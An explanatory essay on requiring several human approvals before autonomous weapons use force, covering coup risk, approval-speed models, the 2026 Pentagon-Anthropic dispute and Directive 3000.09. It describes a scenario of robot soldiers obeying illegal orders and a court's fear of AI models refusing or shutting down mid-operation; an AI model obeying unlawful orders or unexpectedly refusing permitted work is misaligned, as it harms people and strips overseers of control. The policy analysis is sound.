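# Machine-speed warfare and the case for and against requiring several human approvals for force

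## What it means to require several approvals for force

Distributed approval, also called multi-party authorization, means that a state may use armed force only if several independent people or institutions consent. Militaries already apply small versions of this rule. Two officers in an American missile launch center have to turn their keys together, which guards against one of them launching without orders. This does not constrain the US president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Recent proposals for automated forces would constrain leaders too. Drones, robots and the software that directs them would act only after several people had agreed, so that no single leader could use them against a population.

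Critics mostly object that missiles and drone swarms leave no time for several approvals. Governments are meanwhile building such forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants an initial version working by October 1, 2027.

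### The check that soldiers provide

A ruler who wants to use force at home needs people to carry it out, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha commando unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, declined to lead it into Beijing in 1989, but the government sent the troops in under other officers. Still, the possibility of refusal means that a leader has to persuade more people, without knowing beforehand how many will go along.

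*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, starts from this dependence. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, and machines that fully replaced those people would end that reliance. In one scenario, officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a period of tension with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. In some circumstances the robots then carry out illegal orders, with no traitor or malfunction involved. The scenario assumes AI well beyond what existed in 2025, including robots that can do everything a soldier does.

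Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has publicly raised a similar concern, that a drone army would leave too few "fingers on the button" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). The figure he gave was 10 million drones (Business Today, *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army*, 2026). The issue became a political fight in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for his position. The first is that today's systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and the second is that an army without human soldiers has nobody in it to decide whom to shoot. Better engineering would solve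 the first problem but make the second worse, because a reliable drone army is more useful to a usurper than an unreliable one.

One could instead build refusal into the machine. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* asks whether a robot should decline a manifestly unlawful order, and Forethought wants military AI to refuse orders to break the law. This is harder in unclear cases, where somebody has to decide what the law requires. If the machine tries to infer what the people who wrote its rules intended, those people gain a great deal of power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Forethought points out that courts do not pose this danger today because people would ignore a supreme court that claimed executive power and the army would be unlikely to back it, a check that perfectly obedient machines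 would remove.

Requiring several approvals is meant to restore a human check on force, but five approvers acting together hold the same power that the rule took away from one. Their approval also offers little protection if a developer has secretly trained the weapons to obey someone else. Forethought therefore pairs approvals with audits of the AI, several competing suppliers, and off-switches that do not depend on a neural network behaving well. A rule that covered only the largest formations would miss the forces most likely to be misused, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

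### Four levels of decision

A requirement for several approvals is incomplete unless it specifies what people are approving. A state at war makes decisions at four levels, and far fewer people can sensibly take part at the bottom level than at the top.

The decision to go to war is the highest level of approval. In October 2002 hundreds of legislators took part in the votes by which both houses of the US Congress authorized force against Iraq, and the invasion followed five months later. The authorization covered every later strike without a further vote, and it included very little direction for commanders on how to fight.

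Below that, commanders approve an operation and its rules of engagement, the instructions that say when and against whom troops may fire. Requiring several approvals at this level would mean that several people must agree to a plan and its limits. Even with human troops, it is hard to decide how tight those limits should be. In the Falklands War of 1982, British forces attacked Goose Green under a detailed plan divided into phases. *Meaningful human command* (2023) cites the battle as a case where such a plan nearly led to disaster, and contrasts it with orders that set an aim and leave the method to the people on the spot. A House committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the Pentagon's restrictions on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

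This is also the level that matters most for coups, because a president who sends robots into the capital would not seek a declaration of war first. Forethought's main proposal applies at this level. Large groups of autonomous weapons would act on an order only after several people had approved it, bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also sketches an alternative that requires no vote, in which junior officers would each control a small group of weapons and a general would have to go through them to command a large one. This is closer to how armies already work, and it keeps the general dependent on people who can refuse.

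The next step is approving a particular target. General Mike Murray, who commanded troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, told Breaking Defense (2021) that a commander and a handful of staff officers would stand around a mapboard to do this. The unit's lawyer always had a say but not a veto, since the commander made the decision. Murray's point was that a war of long-range missiles and robot swarms would not leave even 30 seconds for this discussion. Approval can also become meaningless when there are too many targets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand recommended targets in a day is rubber-stamping them. This is hard to dispute, since that rate means one target every 86 seconds around the clock. Adding two more approvers would not help if all three had to review the same queue.

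The lowest level is the firing of the weapon. In Ukraine, it typically takes three to six people to hit a single target with one small drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A pilot flies the drone, someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike. Only the commander has engagement authority, the power to order fire on a particular target, but the pilot and the engineer could each stop the strike by refusing to do their part. Nobody designed these vetoes. They exist because the work takes several people, and they disappear when software does it instead. CSIS treats the size of the crew as a burden that only software can remove, while someone worried about coups would see it as a safeguard.

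### Forms of approval

Consent rules also differ in how much one refusal counts. Under unanimity, every approver is a veto holder, a person or institution whose refusal alone blocks the use of force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires unanimous approval from three senior officials for most new autonomous weapons, though they approve a type of weapon, not a particular attack. Threshold approval requires a set number of approvals from a larger group, such as three of five.

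Requiring every approver to consent gives more protection against unlawful orders than requiring only some of them to, but it is far less dependable in an emergency. Suppose each of five approvers, judging independently, would consent to 20 percent of unlawful orders and would fail to approve 5 percent of lawful ones because they were unreachable or mistaken. If all five must consent, about 3 in 10,000 unlawful orders get through (0.2⁵), but nearly a quarter of lawful orders are blocked (1 − 0.95⁵). If any three are enough, about 6 percent of unlawful orders get through and about one lawful order in a thousand is blocked.

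Both results assume that the five approvers decide independently. If they always vote alike, because one leader appointed them or because they all read the same faulty screen, they will approve one unlawful order in five under either rule, as a lone approver would. The number of approvers may therefore matter less than who appoints them and who can dismiss them.

Under a right to halt, force goes ahead unless someone stops it, whereas a consent rule blocks force until people approve it. A right to halt adds no delay at the start, which makes it attractive for fast weapons. The safeguard works only if the person who can halt the weapon notices what is happening, understands it and can still reach the weapon.

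Reviewing a use of force afterwards cannot block it. One example of such review is the annual report Congress requires through 2029 on the United States' approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Review can deter officers who expect to answer for a strike later, but it is nearly useless against a successful coup because the coup's leaders would pick the reviewers.

### The operator's role

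Debates about autonomous weapons mostly use different terms, which describe what the operator does after the machine is switched on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American definitions. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Guided missiles that find their own way after launch can belong to this class. With a human "on the loop", the machine selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it. US policy does not prohibit this last kind.

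There is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", a problem Tan (2026) addresses in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The CSIS paper shows how loosely people use such terms. It reports that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The same paper argues that the Pentagon should count targeting software as a weapon. This matters for approvals because a rule that covers only the drone does not cover the software that picks its target.

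None of the labels depends on how many people have to agree. A state can satisfy the strictest operator rule with no distributed approval at all, since a single leader who approves long lists of targets is "in the loop" for every one of them. It can also have distributed approval without meeting that rule, for example if five institutions jointly approve the release of a weapon that then searches for targets with nobody watching.

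The phrase "human in the loop" suggests more human control than it guarantees. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, observes that time pressure and complexity may make oversight more formal than meaningful. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) considers the phrase inadequate and sets further conditions: staff must be able to reject the model's recommendation and see what shaped it, doubtful cases must go automatically to a higher level, and a model's output must never trigger force directly. The last condition would rule out letting a machine fire while a human only watches, which is how many defenses against incoming missiles work.

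### The dispute

According to the handicap argument, a state that requires distributed approval will lose to one that does not, because its rival's machines will find, choose and strike targets while its own approvers are still conferring. There are four main positions on this claim. The first is to abandon distributed approval, at least in combat. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, supports this by arguing that human control inside machine-speed systems is at best an illusion, which would apply even more to control by several humans. The second is to move approval earlier. A view put forward at West Point's Modern War Institute is that people control such systems mainly when they design them and set their limits, and *Meaningful human command* proposes something similar for commanders, who would issue directives to the weapon in advance. The third is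 to require strict approval only for force that a state uses against people on its own territory, and to leave external combat freer. Forethought raises the possibility of a strict version in which autonomous weapons may never fire on citizens. The fourth is to limit automation by agreement, so that rivals accept the same delays. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) favors arms control for military AI, but concedes that inspectors have no tool for software comparable to the neutron detectors that once distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

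## The argument that requiring many approvals loses wars

The handicap argument has four premises:

1. Approvals take time.
2. Some combat ends before people can approve anything.
3. Rivals will drop approvals and let their machines act at once.
4. Defeat costs more than the abuse that approvals prevent.

If all four are true, a state that insists on distributed approval in fast combat risks its survival to guard against a smaller danger. The argument may hold even if only the opening hours of a war are fast, since one side could destroy the other's radars, satellites and air bases while the other side's approvers were still conferring. The side that was hit would then have little left to strike with, even if its approvers consented to every later strike. Two governments that both prefer to keep approvals could still each have a reason to drop their own if neither can tell whether the other's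 software still waits for approval.

Writers on war have predicted for 25 years that combat will become faster than human decision-making. Thomas Adams, a retired American officer, argued in 2001 that weapons were becoming too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, used the term "hyperwar" for combat in which people make almost none of the decisions between observing a target and acting on it. Some Chinese military writers describe a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human minds can no longer keep up and commanders have to leave decisions to machines. These forecasts are evidence of what soldiers expect more than of what will happen.

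The evidence that rivals have stopped requiring human approval for force is weaker than proponents of this argument suggest. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, expect a government equipped with AI to make decisions in real time, and they describe China's AI companies as already tightly integrated with its military. That integration does not show that the military now fires without a person's approval.

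A state deciding whether to require several approvals has to weigh how likely defeat and a coup are as well as how bad each would be, so the premise that defeat is worse is incomplete. Defeat may well be worse, partly because a conqueror would abolish the courts and legislatures that held the vetoes. If it were twice as bad, approvals that cut the chance of a coup by two percentage points would be worth having unless they raised the chance of defeat by more than one point. Nobody knows how much approvals would change either probability.

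### How long several approvals take

Each extra approver adds delay if everyone has to agree, but does not necessarily do so under a threshold rule such as three of five.

In a simple model, approvers respond independently, and each one's response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 seconds. This means that someone who has not yet answered is always equally likely to answer in the next second, however long the wait has been. One approver takes 60 seconds on average. If three approvers must all agree, the first answer takes 20 seconds on average, because any of the three might supply it. The second takes another 30 seconds and the third another 60, for a total of 110. If five people are asked and any three approvals are enough, the first answer takes 12 seconds on average, the second another 15 and the third another 20. The total of 47 seconds is shorter than the wait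 for a single approver, because nobody has to wait for the two slowest people.

The threshold rule also works better when some approvers can't be reached. If each approver is reachable 95 percent of the time, all three members of a unanimous panel are reachable 86 percent of the time (0.95³), while at least three members of a five-person panel are reachable 99.9 percent of the time.

Averages can mislead here because an approval is worthless unless it arrives within the time budget, the interval between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can work. The table combines both assumptions and shows how often approval would come in time if every approver who answers says yes.

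| Time available for approval | One approver | All of three | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 30 seconds | 37% | 5% | 27% |
| 90 seconds | 74% | 40% | 88% |
| 5 minutes | 94% | 84% | 99.8% |

Requiring approval from three of five people works better than relying on a lone approver once there are about 45 seconds to decide. With less time it works worse, but the lone approver also fails more than half the time. At ten seconds, the handicap argument therefore applies to any human approval, and almost as strongly to a single commander as to a panel. As an argument against requiring several approvals in particular, it is strongest when there is a minute or two to decide and every approver has to agree.

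The model overstates the threshold rule's speed advantage because it allows instant answers, whereas real approvers have to read the screen and think. If 30 of the 60 seconds are fixed reading time and the rest varies, getting approval from three of five people takes about 54 seconds on average, compared with 60 for a single approver and 85 for a unanimous three. Asking more people shortens the wait for someone to become available, but it does not help anyone understand the situation faster. The advantage would disappear if the approvers wanted to discuss the decision with each other.

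The three-of-five rule is faster, but it gives no single holder a veto. Blocking an order takes three refusals, so a leader who wants to misuse the force needs only three willing holders. If each holder wrongly consents one time in five, as assumed earlier, the rule lets through about 6 percent of unlawful orders, compared with 0.8 percent for a unanimous panel of three. It also favors haste, because the three fastest to agree can authorize an order before a more careful colleague has finished reading it.

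As a compromise, a state that wanted a court to keep its veto could require consent from the court and any two of the other four approvers. In the model, this takes 71 seconds on average, 11 seconds longer than with a lone approver, and enough approvers can be reached 95 percent of the time. However, a real court might not be able to answer within a minute.

All of these figures assume that approvers fail independently, but an attack on communications would make them fail together. If there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has cut a network all five approvers share, three of them can respond at most 90 percent of the time. Asking fifty people on the same network would not raise that limit. A competent enemy would cut the network just before attacking, so the chance of an outage when approval is most urgent could be much higher than 10 percent.

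Placing the approvers in different locations and connecting them by separate links would restore some of their independence. The designers would still have to decide what the weapons do when no approver answers. If the weapons stay locked, an enemy can keep the state from using them by jamming its communications. But a usurper could cut the lines himself and use the weapons if they unlock without a reply.

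### The American push for speed

The pressure to drop approvals was visible in US policy throughout 2026. On January 9 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI does what people intend. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to judge risks as if the country were at war. One of his seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

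Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. As written, this power could let the board waive the rule that three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons, because that rule comes from a department directive.

Most of the strategy concerns how fast the military buys and installs software, not how fast it fires. An army could adopt every new model within a month and still require three people to approve a strike, or it could buy slowly and automate its weapons completely. The phrase "speed wins" doesn't distinguish between the two, and evidence that slow procurement is harmful does little to show that slow approval loses battles.

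In the strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under such a contract, a supplier cannot use its own policies to refuse a lawful use, however dangerous it thinks that use would be.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a military contract worth up to $200 million. That fall the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how Claude could be used. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass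 surveillance of Americans.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense. He worried about their reliability and objected that the safeguards they needed did not exist. He said he had offered to help make the systems more reliable and that the department had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

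This is why the phrase "any lawful use" mattered so much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and only wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. If Amodei is right about the law, a promise to stay within it rules out much less than it seems to. Parnell's assurance about weapons is also hard to reconcile with an interview in Pirate Wires, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, did not deny that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons.

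Michael's case rested partly on speed. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he and Amodei clashed in early December 2025 over a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States. Michael later said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Calling a software company while a missile is in the air would be one of the worst forms of distributed approval. In another version of the scenario, reported by SecurityWeek, Michael gave the United States 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese missile. In the model above, three of five approvers would usually answer within 90 seconds, but some of that time is needed to track the missile and reach it.

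The missile example is weaker evidence about the dispute than Michael suggested. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable to automation in missile defense, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its two usage restrictions. The two sides therefore seem to have been closest on the kind of combat where the handicap argument is strongest. They still disagreed about autonomous weapons in general and about surveillance of Americans, which does not have to be done within 90 seconds.

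The government's better argument was that suppliers should not have a veto over military decisions. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a reasonable objection to giving a company a veto, though not to vetoes held by judges or legislators. A chief executive's independence from the president makes him useful as a check, but voters did not choose him and cannot remove him. Amodei accepts that the department, and not private companies,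 makes military decisions.

Anthropic's veto was also weak because its restrictions existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government also had other possible suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions agreements with eight AI companies, announced in May 2026, to put their systems on the department's classified networks. If the government needs only one willing supplier, it can proceed even if the other seven refuse.

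Hegseth nevertheless treated the refusal as a threat. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might compromise military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since they treat Claude as both dangerous and essential. He refused Hegseth's demand on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated it a risk under two laws.

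### From one supplier to a general rule

On June 5 Trump turned the objection to supplier vetoes into general policy by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, he justifies faster adoption of AI partly on the grounds that rivals are deploying autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The handicap argument relies on the same premise about rivals, and Trump gives no evidence for it in the memorandum.

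Trump directed agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. He also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

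Trump's memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the new memorandum drops several layers of review before deployment but keeps the language on human accountability and civil liberties. It bans the use of AI for unlawful surveillance but leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads, with no dedicated body or reporting duty. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights lip service. The criticism has some merit, because the officials who would enforce the ban would also be using the systems.

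Under NSPM-11, the government could still require approval from several of its own officials. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which suggests one person at each level, but nothing in it stops Congress or the department from requiring three. It is more doubtful that the memorandum would allow an independent public body to hold an off-switch. Its text bars only companies and adversaries from holding such power, but the White House's summary extends the ban to any entity, "commercial or otherwise", that acts without prior approval.

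Congress has pushed back a little. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a way to stop them. It would also forbid letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and would write the Pentagon's existing review of new autonomous weapons into law so that a waiver board could not waive it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). None of the provisions the article describes would require a second person to approve an attack.

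### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no real basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. The government did not seem to expect this either. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their contract talks that "we are very close here". Lin struck down the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

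On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. It applied a broader 2018 law, under which a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

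Anthropic told the court that it has no remote switch, and Lin had found the same a month earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever, so the risk comes from the next model rather than the installed one. That is a better argument than the fear of a kill switch, though Lin's order says that the department and outside cloud companies test every new model before approving it. Such tests should catch most refusals, but they could miss one that appears only in unusual combat conditions. The majority held that Hegseth could drop Claude entirely without examining every use of it.

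Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive subversion, which does not describe a company that openly enforces its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling matters for proposals to build checks into the weapons themselves. A company that trained a military AI to refuse unlawful orders, or to wait for three approvals, without the government asking for it might fall under the majority's definition. Governments could still demand such features, but the check would then depend on the consent of the people it is meant to constrain, unless a legislature imposed it.

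Judges may not be dependable veto holders in wartime either. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges this reluctant to interfere with military purchasing would probably be even more reluctant to stop an attack.

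On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

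## Approving force in advance and exempting urgent defence

Approvers could consent to a class of actions, within stated limits of target, place and time, days before a threat appears. The handicap argument depends on the assumption that they have to answer afterwards. With advance authorization, machines would fire at their own speed, but only inside those limits. Militaries already practice a version of this whenever commanders issue rules of engagement. Requiring several independent people to consent to the limits would be new, and so would building those limits into the weapon.

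Deciding in advance also makes stricter rules practical, because a state with a day to decide can require unanimity and lose little speed. In the earlier example, unanimity stopped far more unlawful orders than a three-of-five rule, but the approvers were judging actual orders. Approvers deciding in advance would have only a description of future orders to judge, and would probably miss more of the unlawful ones.

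### A ship's defenses for 72 hours

Suppose a destroyer is about to escort tankers through a strait where its government expects attacks. Five veto holders, including a judge and an opposition legislator, receive a request on Sunday, and all of them consent to these terms:

- The ship's weapons may fire automatically at missiles, and at aircraft and boats with nobody aboard, if these are heading for the ship or a tanker.
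- They may do so only while the ship is inside a box of 60 by 40 nautical miles, and only at objects within 20 miles of it.
- The authorization runs from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday.
- Automatic fire stops if the weapons hit anything outside the target class, use more than 40 interceptors, or lose contact with the operator who can override them. Any of the five can also withdraw consent.

On Tuesday a missile flying just above the waves crosses the radar horizon 27 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second it will arrive in 90 seconds, and the ship fires at once. Under the response times assumed earlier, all five approvers would have answered within 90 seconds only 28 percent of the time, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile.

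An hour later a fast boat with people aboard approaches. It is outside the target class, so the captain has to decide under the ordinary rules whether to fire. On Wednesday the crew traces the missile to a launcher on shore. The ship may shoot down whatever the launcher fires next, but hitting the launcher would need fresh consent, even though it might protect the tankers better. Automatic fire ends at noon on Thursday unless the five have renewed it. If it ends, the captain can still approve each shot, which may be fast enough against a slow drone but often won't be against a missile.

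Approving force in advance prevents an enemy from disabling the ship's defenses by jamming its links to the approvers. But jamming can also keep a withdrawal of consent from reaching the ship. A short authorization limits the damage, because it expires within 72 hours even if the withdrawal never arrives.

Short authorizations use up the approvers' attention. One ship would need about 120 of them a year, and a fleet of 50 would need about 6,000, or 17 a day. Five busy approvers would soon sign them without reading them. They could instead authorize force for a month at a time, or for the whole fleet at once, but limits that fit 50 ships in different waters will be looser than limits written for one strait.

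### The American exemption for urgent defense

The closest thing in American policy to advance approval by several people is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires three senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

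They approve a description, much as the ship's five approvers do. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures later change enough to fall outside that description. It must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. But the directive does not specify a number of hours or miles, the approval has no expiry date, and all the approvers answer to the same president.

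Some weapons are exempt from this review. The main exemption is narrow, covering only operator-supervised weapons that fire at "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".

"Operator-supervised" means that somebody can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but nobody has to approve the shot beforehand.

"Local defense" is limited to protecting places with people in them, either fixed installations or crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft. The directive does not define how far "local" extends.

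The phrase "to intercept attempted attacks" requires an attack to be under way. A time-critical attack leaves too few seconds to decide, while a saturation attack involves too many incoming weapons to handle one by one. More approvers might help against a saturation attack if they divided the targets among themselves, but they could not create more time to decide in a time-critical one.

"Materiel" means equipment, so an exempt weapon may not select people as targets. But a crewed aircraft is also materiel, and American Patriot batteries killed airmen when they shot down friendly planes in 2003. The terms in the ship example are stricter because they exclude anything with a person aboard. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons that select people, but refers them to the three officials.

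Once the officials have approved an autonomous weapon for offensive use, the directive does not require anyone to approve its individual targets, so the exemption is not an exception to a rule that humans must approve each attack. A state that required several approvals for every attack except urgent defense would therefore be far stricter than the United States. The directive is evidence that officials can write a rule separating urgent defense from other uses of force, but it provides little evidence about how distributed approval would work for those other uses.

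Exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement, which has its own delays. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones.

### How the exemption grew

The exemption was narrower in the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

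| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt defenses | Anything except people | Equipment only |
| Defense of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | Weapon must be on board | Weapon may be elsewhere on a network |
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack |
| Required limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area |
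| Who may request a waiver | Three named officials | Any one of four |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | No longer singled out for protection |

Networked defense is a modest extension, because the interceptor best placed to save a ship may be on another ship. The clause on uncrewed craft goes much further. It covers supervised weapons that engage equipment "for defending" deployed drones and robot vessels, and it omits the words "local", "intercept" and "time-critical or saturation". The omission looks deliberate, since the directive's flow chart repeats most of it. A robot boat has no crew to protect it, which is a reason to let it defend itself automatically, but there is less need to skip the review because losing the boat kills no one.

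The waiver clause also became looser. In 2012 the under secretary for policy, the acquisition chief and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review for urgent military need. The text joins the three with "and", which suggests a joint request. Since 2023 any one of four officials has been able to ask, so the requester and the deputy secretary can together set aside a review that otherwise requires three people. Neither version puts an end date on a waiver. The 2023 clause also dropped the 2012 rule that the legal review could not be waived, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct one.

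### The rewrite and the defense bill

The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have finished one without announcing it, though the law requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days.

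A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is wrong, because the directive allows weapons that pick their own targets once activated. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before switching the weapon on. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last revision under President Biden, is not very worried about the new one, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable when the concern is accidents, but it doesn't address the risk of a coup. Horowitz still wants Congress to put the human role into law.

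The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would do some of this. It would write the existing review into law and require fail-safes for manual control, records of how a weapon chose its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Those records would make later review much more useful. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts, but the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee's draft would not.

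O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. One commander alone could satisfy that provision. If Congress wrote the 2023 review into law unchanged, it would presumably also make the broad exemption for defending drones permanent.

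Senate Democrats blocked the bill on July 14 to protest the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version later that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version was still the committee draft in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards, so the provisions were still proposals at that point.

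### When defense becomes attack

Critics of a defensive exemption fear that it will expand to cover attacks, most obviously through pre-emptive strikes. Destroying a truck loaded with five drones takes one missile, while shooting the drones down after launch takes at least five interceptors, so a commander short of interceptors will want to call the strike on the truck defensive.

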